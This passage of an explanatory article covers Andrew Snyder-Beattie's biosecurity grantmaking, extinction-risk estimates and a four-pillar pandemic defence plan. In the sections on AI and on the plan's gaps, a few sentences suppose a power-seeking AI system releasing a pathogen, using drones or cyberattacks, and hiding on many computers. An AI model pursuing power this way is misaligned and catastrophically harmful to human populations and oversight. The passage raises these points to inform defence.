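In the second case, from 2011, two laboratories had made a bird flu virus able to spread between mammals. Publishing the mutations could help an attacker, but it could also help health agencies recognise a dangerous natural strain.

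Secrecy did more harm in the third case. Researchers who believed they had found a new type of botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence because there was no known antitoxin. Withholding the sequence also made it harder for other groups to develop one. When other laboratories eventually tested the strain, they found that an existing antitoxin worked.

Even a warning can backfire. Lewis and colleagues note that American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme. A late attempt to suppress a result can also draw attention to it. Lewis and colleagues argue that whether to share an idea depends partly on who the likely attackers are. A few highly skilled attackers would probably discover an easy idea anyway, so sharing it does little harm and helps defenders, but many unskilled attackers might never find it unless someone published it.

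The authors advise scientists to consider these risks before starting an experiment, asking how much a result would add to what is already public and whether it would supply the hardest missing step. They also advise releasing the result in the way that helps defenders most relative to attackers, for example by checking who receives the details.

This caution hampers the debate about extinction risk, because outsiders cannot check arguments that nobody will publish. Thorstad complains that he has struggled to get people who give high estimates to tell him directly what the threat is.

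### Biology compared with AI

In his August 2025 interview, Snyder-Beattie put the chance of a biological catastrophe that would threaten human survival at 1% to 3%. He cited a separate estimate of about 50% for a pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19 within 25 years. He said fewer than 100 people worked full-time on strategies that covered the worst cases.

He also thought the problem was tractable. An attack can cost thousands of times less than the defence against it, but germs cannot pass through walls or good filters, so he believes defenders who are willing to pay can protect most people. His team's four pillars, described in the next section, build on this idea.

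When the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked why he had not chosen AI, Snyder-Beattie replied that AI risk was probably at most ten times as important as biological risk. If someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at 30%, he said, then 1% to 3% from biology is close enough for neglectedness and tractability to decide which to work on. The 30% was an example, not his own forecast. With those figures, an extra worker in biosecurity would have to remove 10 to 30 times as large a share of the risk as an extra worker in AI safety to reduce the chance of extinction by the same amount. That is possible in a field of under 100 people, but he did not estimate how much larger the share would be.

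The two risks also overlap. Wiblin suggested that AI models anyone can download might let a few dozen people do work that had once required thousands of Soviet scientists. Snyder-Beattie agreed that this was troubling, but added that attackers would still need physical materials, which suppliers could refuse to sell them. He also said that an AI system seeking power might release a pathogen itself, since it could not catch the disease. Good defences would make that strategy less attractive, so some biosecurity work would also reduce the risk from AI.

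The evidence on AI assistance is still disputed. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded from the studies then available that existing models posed no immediate risk, but much more capable models have since replaced them. Sceptics have argued that laboratory work requires practical skill as well as textbook knowledge, and Wiblin has discussed a newer test, the Virology Capabilities Test, which examines whether AI can help with that skill too. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI might raise the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, or 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five forecasters reviewed the work and gave similar median estimates, with high uncertainty. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled biological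 attack. None of this evidence measures the chance of extinction.

### Disputes over the 1% to 3% estimate

Snyder-Beattie did not say exactly what period his estimate covers. If the period is a century, his estimate is about 9 to 26 times the upper limit that he, Ord and Bonsall had calculated for the risk of natural extinction, which was 1 in 87,000 a year, or roughly 0.1% a century. The two figures are compatible because the limit excludes engineered pathogens. If both are right, natural pandemics can account for only a small part of his estimate, and human action must account for nearly all the rest.

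His estimate is also much higher than two of the three he published with Millett. Even 1% per century is about 70 times their highest power-law figure. They had warned that their historical models left out the main source of future risk, technology that would let many more people build advanced weapons. This omission is a reason to expect a higher number, but it does not show how much higher.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, provides another comparison. The organisers asked 89 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on short-term predictions, and 80 experts to estimate various risks to humanity. The organisers asked about extinction from pathogens only in surveys before and after the main discussions, because of information hazards. Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, later published the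 results on biological risk.

| Source | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ord (2020) | Existential catastrophe within a century | 3.3% |
| Oxford conference survey (2008) | Extinction by 2100 | 2.05% |
| Snyder-Beattie (2025) | Catastrophe threatening human survival, period unstated | 1%–3% |
| Tournament's biorisk experts | Fewer than 5,000 survivors by 2100 | 1.01% |
| Tournament's superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 survivors by 2100 | 0.012% |
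| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, power law | Extinction within a century | 0.005%–0.014% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, laboratory research | Extinction within a century | 0.00016%–0.008% |

The biorisk experts' median is within Snyder-Beattie's range, but only seven of them completed the final survey. The organisers had recruited partly through groups concerned with existential risk, and Williams warns that the experts are unlikely to represent their field. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the experts expected fewer biological attacks that killed at least 100,000 people than the superforecasters did, but thought extinction from engineered pathogens 100 times more likely. They may not have considered how their answers fit together, or they may have had in mind a danger that the other questions didn't cover, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

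Superforecasters have not shown that their skill extends to events 80 years away. Many forecasters in the tournament doubted that anyone would want a weapon so hard to aim. Snyder-Beattie considers this a strong argument, but points out that the Soviet Union invested heavily in smallpox weapons anyway.

The disagreement between the experts and the superforecasters matters even to people who care only about the near future. With a 5% discount rate, the 2017 method gives a cost of about $2,600 per life-year using the experts' figure and $220,000 using the superforecasters'.

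Thorstad thinks that estimates of 1% or more are too high, and argues that Millett and Snyder-Beattie gave little credible support even for their much lower figures. They relied on the Gryphon report, which models at most 80 million deaths and never mentions existential risk in about a thousand pages, so they had to assume the step from a pandemic to extinction themselves. Thorstad also quotes a weapons expert who believed the Soviet programme never produced a weapon that would change the outcome of a battle. That is good evidence that it is hard to make biological weapons useful, but a weapon can be useless in battle because nobody can control its spread.

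One reader replied to Thorstad that amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than today's, and that nobody could have empirical evidence of this yet. In *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, Lewis is more cautious than Snyder-Beattie's number might suggest. He considers these risks a possible global priority but calls every source of evidence for them "equivocal".

### How much future is at stake

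Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* challenges the other half of the 2017 calculation, the 10¹⁶ life-years that would be lost to extinction. If humanity survives one danger but still faces others, it may not last another million years. At a constant extinction risk of 1% per century, for example, it would survive for about 10,000 years on average. A population of 10 billion would then have about 10¹⁴ life-years ahead of it, and each life-year saved would cost 100 times as much as Millett and Snyder-Beattie calculated. On this view, preventing extinction in any one century is less valuable if the risk will remain high in later centuries.

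Ord defended his former co-author's assumption in a reply to the paper. He argued that assuming the risk will stay high is more contentious than assuming humanity will last as long as a typical species. The nautilus has survived for about 500 million years. A 1 in 400 chance of lasting that long would add 1.25 million years to humanity's expected future, slightly more than the million years implied by the rounded figure of 10¹⁶. But Ord acknowledged that much of the expected value then comes from a small chance of an enormous future, and that there may be good reasons not to compare options this way.

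*Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective?* summarises a different problem raised by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden. They accept that preventing extinction may be as valuable as its advocates say, but argue that preventing some other shocks to the population could be just as valuable.

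## Leading the biosecurity programme at Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving

Snyder-Beattie joined Open Philanthropy in April 2019 to lead its work on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. The programme was then about four years old and had been without a permanent head for some time.

### From programme officer to managing director

The first programme officer was Jaime Yassif, a former science adviser at the US Department of Defense, according to Open Philanthropy's *New Team Members*. She managed about $40 million in grants. In 2018 her colleague Claire Zabel presented the programme to a conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. In that talk, *Open Philanthropy Project update on biosecurity*, Zabel said that few of them worked on biosecurity.

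Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote on 8 April 2019 in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* that the programme's new officer would start later that month. He named Snyder-Beattie as that officer in his next annual review, *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*.

Snyder-Beattie had probably left FHI a little earlier. Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, gave Oxford £20,000, partly for his research costs. Its undated notice of the grant describes him as having "recently served" as FHI's director of research.

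His role grew through several promotions, though their dates are uncertain. He was a programme officer with a team of five when Open Philanthropy posted the job advert *Executive Assistant, Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*. He was a senior programme officer when he reviewed Founders Pledge's guide for donors, *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*. An Open Philanthropy newsletter from autumn 2025 lists him as programme director. The organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November, and by June 2026 he was managing director, with ten colleagues on his team.

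### Grants and how he finds them

By June 2026 the programme had made more than 140 grants worth over $260 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*. That total includes grants from before his time. According to his current biography, he has directed over $200 million, which is roughly the total minus Yassif's $40 million.

One of the largest grants came within months of his arrival. In September 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $19.5 million over three years for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies epidemics and advises governments. It later raised the sum to $20.2 million, as Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* records. Snyder-Beattie was the grant investigator, the staff member who examines a proposed grant and recommends it. The grant funded policy research and advocacy, and the Emerging Leaders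 in Biosecurity Initiative, of which he is an alumnus. A further $10 million followed in 2023.

In February 2020, he also investigated a $2.97 million grant to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a panel of former US officials. Other grants were meant to bring new people into the field. Open Philanthropy gave Johns Hopkins $1.86 million to train four PhD students and four master's students in major biological risks. It also gave about $2.1 million directly to people early in their careers, nearly four times the $570,000 Zabel had recommended for the same purpose in 2018.

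Most of the applicants for that early-career money answered an open call, but Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours in August 2025 that very few of his team's grants start with an application. He compares the work to venture capital or headhunting. He thinks a grantmaker should personally do the first 5% of a project to understand it, learn who does good work in the field, and then persuade the best people to take the project on. He said he can often think of only one person able to do a job.

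This approach suits a field where many of the projects he wants do not exist yet. It also makes the programme dependent on who his team knows. He argues that his team's research is better because it is tied to funding decisions, and that many researchers write reports wrongly believing that someone will use them. He counts his own master's thesis, on the probability of finding alien life, among the "very silly things" he did early in his career.

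### Prevention

In 2025 most of the programme's budget went on preventing catastrophes. One priority is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make custom DNA check orders for dangerous sequences before filling them. The programme funds better screening methods and efforts to write screening into regulation. It also funds safeguards that stop AI models from explaining how to make a biological weapon.

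Better AI design tools could weaken screening by producing dangerous sequences that don't resemble any known pathogen. Snyder-Beattie expects defenders to keep up, because checking a design should be easier than creating one. But that would help only if all the companies had equally good tools and used them.

Another priority is a norm against making mirror bacteria, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror images of life's usual molecules. Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. All known life uses right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. Immune systems have evolved to recognise those forms, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium, which could then multiply in the blood by feeding on simple nutrients that have no handedness. Other animals and perhaps plants would be vulnerable for the same reason, so people might catch the bacteria from soil or dust as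 well as from each other.

Snyder-Beattie does not expect mirror bacteria to displace ordinary ones. Viruses could not infect mirror bacteria, but the bacteria would find little food in most environments and could not swap genes with other bacteria to adapt. He puts the chance that a release would be catastrophic above 10% but probably below 80%. He estimates that all US antibiotic production would protect only about 10% of Americans, who would have to take the drugs every day for life.

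Most of the scientists who once hoped to build mirror bacteria now oppose it, but they are still debating which earlier steps to rule out. Snyder-Beattie thinks most mirror proteins are harmless, but that a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, might be too close to a complete organism. He worries that scientists will stop just short of building one and that AI will later make the remaining steps easy. For now the cost, which some scientists estimate at $500 million, is a strong barrier. Aum Shinrikyo spent about $3 million a year on its chemical and biological weapons.

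He thinks the scientists' near-consensus has reduced the risk by "a factor of two, factor of four", and that the chance of extinction from mirror bacteria has fallen from 1–2% to perhaps 0.25%. These figures match only if the risk started at 1% and fell by a factor of four, since a fall from 2% to 0.25% would be a factor of eight. He gave no calculation for either figure.

In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk, Part II*, he writes that the right balance between treaties, laboratory safety and DNA screening depends on how much of the risk comes from each source.

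### Attack and defence

Biosecurity specialists have often assumed that attackers have the advantage, and Snyder-Beattie agrees that they do on cost. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States spent more than $1 billion on over 300 million doses of smallpox vaccine. A researcher later made horsepox, a related virus, for about $100,000. On those figures, defence costs 10,000 times as much as attack, or 1,000 times as much if getting round security checks makes an attack ten times as expensive.

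But he argues that the cost ratio does not settle whether a country willing to pay can protect its people. He imagines one person in a box, with an attacker and a defender who can each release any substance into it. The attacker probably wins. If there are ten people in ten connected boxes and the attacker can infect only the first, the defender can wall off the other nine. Real populations are more like the ten boxes, because people are spread out and a pathogen has to physically reach each of them.

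For the same reason, he thinks it is hopeless to list possible pathogens and prepare a drug or vaccine for each. An attacker could choose something that is not on the list, and until recently nobody would have put mirror bacteria on it. There are far fewer ways into the human body than possible pathogens, and the lungs are the hardest to protect. Their surface area is about 10,000 times that of the eyes, and people cannot stop breathing while they wait for help. Rich countries have largely eliminated diseases that spread through water but still have respiratory pandemics.

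Snyder-Beattie credits much of this thinking to the researcher Carl Shulman, who argued in *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks*, during the COVID-19 pandemic, that sequencing, physical barriers and sterilisation could eventually contain any new pathogen. At first Snyder-Beattie thought that protection against mirror bacteria would have to wait until advanced AI had made the world much richer. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk, Part I*, he writes that existing respirators and air filters now seem sufficient to protect a household, and that protecting tens of millions of people may be affordable.

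In the same essay he attributes more than 95% of existential biological risk to threats that infect people, less than 5% to attacks on agriculture and less than 1% to attacks on the environment. His team tested the agriculture figure by assuming that every crop died at once and none could ever grow again. Bacteria grown on natural gas could still feed the US population for 500 years, using about 15% of the country's gas production and 6% of its electricity. The factories would cost about $500 billion, and Americans would live on existing food stocks during construction. Many other countries have less gas and smaller stocks, so the result is much less reassuring for them.

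### Protective equipment

His team's defence plan has four pillars: protective equipment, protected buildings, detection and medical countermeasures. Snyder-Beattie first described it publicly in the August 2025 interview and published a written version, *The Four Pillars*, that October. The first three pillars are meant to keep people alive and essential services running until there is a drug or vaccine. He thinks they could be in place by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

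The main item is the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber or silicone mask with replaceable filters. Engineers rate masks by their protection factor, the concentration of particles outside the mask divided by the concentration inside. A factor of 100 means the mask keeps out 99% of particles.

| Equipment | Protection factor | Price | Cost per day over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Under 10 | $0.05–$0.10 | $0.05–$0.10 |
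| Disposable N95 mask | 10–100 | $0.50–$1 | $0.25–$0.50 |
| Elastomeric respirator | 100 to over 1,000 | $20–$80 | $0.10–$0.50 |
| Powered respirator, which blows in filtered air | About 10,000 | $600–$2,500 | $5–$15 |
| Suit with its own air supply | About 1 million | $2,000–$10,000 | $50–$100 |

If the respirator also filters exhaled air, the protection factors of two wearers multiply. When both wear one with a factor of 100, exposure falls by a factor of 100 × 100 = 10,000. Under typical workplace conditions, someone with measles infects at most about one person every four minutes on average. Multiplying that time by 10,000 gives 40,000 minutes, or almost 28 days of continuous contact. The calculation does not apply to mirror bacteria in dust or soil, because a respirator filters those only when someone inhales.

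Snyder-Beattie said in the interview that the respirator he was holding would last 20 years in storage and that he was "reasonably confident" of getting the price down to $10. That would be 50 cents per person per year. In the written plan he more cautiously claimed a storage life of more than ten years, and a footnote puts the usual recommendation at about five. CDC's *Tips for Managing Personal Protective Equipment in Your Stockpile* also warns that different parts of a reusable respirator may have different shelf lives. At $10 and five years, the cost is $2 per person per year. At the $50 Wiblin had paid for his own, it is $10. That is still low for a national defence measure, but it is 20 times the figure Snyder-Beattie gave.

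The price also matters for his 2027 target, which is to stockpile 30 million respirators for essential US workers for less than $500 million, or at most about $17 each. At $50 each, they would cost $1.5 billion.

There is independent evidence that supply is a problem. US government departments bought about 2.7 million elastomeric respirators in 2023 and 2024, or 9% of the number he wants. The country's main emergency stockpile held about 540 million disposable N95s in 2022. That would give 50 million essential workers one a day for roughly ten days, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*.

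Delivering respirators may be harder than making them. Snyder-Beattie wants essential workers to have one within 24 hours. One reader of the plan replied that this would require stocks in the right places, enough people to move them and protection against theft, all during a worldwide emergency. Another suggested using the US military's logistics agency, which already delivers supplies after natural disasters.

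Workers would also have to wear the respirators properly. Snyder-Beattie assumes that they would if infection meant almost certain death, and thinks COVID-19 was not deadly enough to produce such discipline. But he says the model he demonstrated fits 90% of faces at the first attempt, which would leave 3 million of 30 million workers without a good seal. Beards break the seal, condensation builds up inside, and health workers find it hard to talk through the mask. When he gave the interview, he had not yet worn one for a full working week, though his team planned to try it.

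### Protected buildings

People have to take their respirators off to eat and sleep. If a disease spreads only between people, they can do so safely by staying apart. But they would need clean buildings if the pathogen persisted in the environment. Snyder-Beattie's team calls creating such buildings biohardening.

Glycol vapour may be the cheapest option. Propylene glycol is an ingredient of stage fog, and the gas industry uses large quantities of a related chemical, triethylene glycol. Snyder-Beattie says that the vapours kill pathogens by drying them out and damaging their membranes, and that they work at concentrations too low to see. The vapours reduced airborne pathogens by a factor of about 10,000 in experiments in military barracks in the 1940s. He calls that close to a best case, and expects a factor of about 30 in an ordinary building, where fresh air keeps carrying the vapour away.

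Ventilation also affects how many buildings the supply could cover. The United States makes about 80,000 tonnes of triethylene glycol a year. His team estimates that a cubic metre of building needs between 0.5 and 30 grams a year, depending on the ventilation rate and the vapour concentration required. US production would cover little more than the country's industrial buildings at 30 grams, but every building in the country about twice over at 0.5 grams.

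Snyder-Beattie describes glycol vapours as extremely safe, but he also wants more studies of long-term exposure. Experience with stage fog doesn't settle the question, because audiences breathe it for an evening, while families in an emergency might breathe glycol day and night for months. The risk from long-term exposure could still be worth taking in a catastrophe.

If the air outside were heavily contaminated, people would have to filter it. A fan can blow air into a house through a high-grade filter, raising the pressure inside slightly so that air leaks out through the cracks instead of in. Laboratories keep mice without immune systems alive in a similar way, and David Vetter, a boy with a severe immune deficiency, lived for 12 years in sterile rooms and a plastic enclosure. Snyder-Beattie's team calculates that many American households could improvise a system from their furnace fan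 and the fibreglass in their walls.

In August 2025 nobody was working on the idea full-time, and when Wiblin asked whether it would be as reliable as it sounded, Snyder-Beattie replied, "Someone needs to test it." He proposes spending $5–10 million a year on a guidebook. To pass his test, a randomly chosen group of people should be able to use it to convert a building within two weeks and reduce the pathogens inside by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. The fans would also need electricity, so power station workers would have to keep working, wearing respirators.

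### Detection

Equipment doesn't help against a disease that nobody has noticed. HIV spread for decades before doctors discovered it, because severe symptoms usually take eight to ten years to appear. An airborne virus with a similar delay could infect most of the world before anyone noticed it.

The programme therefore funds the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a team of about ten people who use metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of looking for particular germs. They test wastewater from more than 20 places in the United States and have swabbed passengers on the Boston subway. In one Missouri city they found influenza C, a type thought to be rare, at about the same level as influenza A.

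In August 2025 Snyder-Beattie expected that by the end of that year the system would be able to detect a new pathogen before it had infected 1% of the population, which he admitted was "not very good". His target is 0.1%, for less than $100 million a year. If infections double every three days, it takes about 27 days to go from 0.1% to half the population, and about 17 days from 1%. Detecting the pathogen ten days earlier is expensive, since finding something a tenth as common requires roughly ten times as much sequencing.

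The method could also miss a dangerous bacterium that resembled a harmless one, because the team filters out most bacteria to pick out viruses. A scientist in Nigeria responded to the plan by pointing out that many regions have no central sewers and cannot afford the sequencing supplies. A member of the observatory's team suggested nasal swabs and a cheaper type of sequencer, and offered to share the team's research documents. Another reader asked how many people would take drastic precautions because of a strange signal in wastewater when nobody was ill.

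### Medical countermeasures

Snyder-Beattie expects that a drug or vaccine would eventually have to end the emergency, but he does not rely on having one quickly. Researchers took almost a year to produce COVID-19 vaccines. An international effort aims to cut that to 100 days, but the Omicron variant infected about 80% of China's population within six weeks. An attacker could also design a pathogen to disable the immune response that vaccines depend on.

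He is more hopeful about the long run because of what he calls the wrench hypothesis. Anything that copies itself must take in nutrients and process them with complicated molecular machinery, so there should always be some simpler molecule that jams the machinery, like a wrench in gears. Most antibiotics and antivirals work this way. An attacker could design molecules that jam human cells instead, but those would be poisons and could not spread by themselves. Defenders would still have to find the right molecule, check that it is safe and make enough of it in time, and Snyder-Beattie does not think this is possible within a few years.

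### What the plan leaves out

One researcher objected that the plan consists of technologies and omits border control. Island countries such as New Zealand and Taiwan could keep a pathogen out if they had warning. In the researcher's studies, places that excluded COVID-19 had fewer deaths than normal in 2020–21, with no clear reduction in economic growth.

Snyder-Beattie acknowledges other weaknesses in his plan. The Soviet Union planned to use biological weapons after a nuclear attack, and his plan might not work in a country whose power stations and roads had been destroyed. An AI system that released a pathogen might also use drones or cyberattacks. He assumes that other countries would stop an attacker after the first release. This is more plausible if the attacker is a state or a terrorist group than if it is an AI running on many hidden computers.

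### Work since August 2025

The programme helped set up a nonprofit to design, make and distribute cheap respirators. When Snyder-Beattie gave the interview, the nonprofit had an interim chief executive and about three full-time staff. The programme then advertised for more grantmakers and new grantees, as *Open Philanthropy's Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness* reports. Members of his team have started publishing their research on a blog, which they announced in *Introducing Defenses in Depth*. One of the first posts was on improvising a high-grade shelter. Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit founded in 2023, works on respirators, glycol vapours and germ-killing ultraviolet light, and has received about $1.85 million from Coefficient Giving, according to Longterm Wiki's *Blueprint Biosecurity*, a secondary source.

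### Influence on policy

The programme has funded several organisations that advise the US government on biosecurity. The 2019 Johns Hopkins grant was partly for advocacy, and the Bipartisan Commission exists to recommend policy. Open Philanthropy also gave the Federation of American Scientists $480,000 for a biosecurity fellowship, on Snyder-Beattie's recommendation. The federation has since called for stockpiles of reusable respirators, which he also promotes. Its support is therefore weaker evidence for the idea than support from an organisation with no ties to the programme. In a field this small, a dominant funder can end up funding both the people who make proposals and the experts best able to criticise them.

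In the programme's defence, it publishes its grants and often names the investigator, so outsiders can see these connections. The case for respirators also has support that does not depend on the programme's money. A US government agency funded the development of the respirator model Snyder-Beattie demonstrated, and federal departments were already buying elastomeric respirators before he made his plan public.
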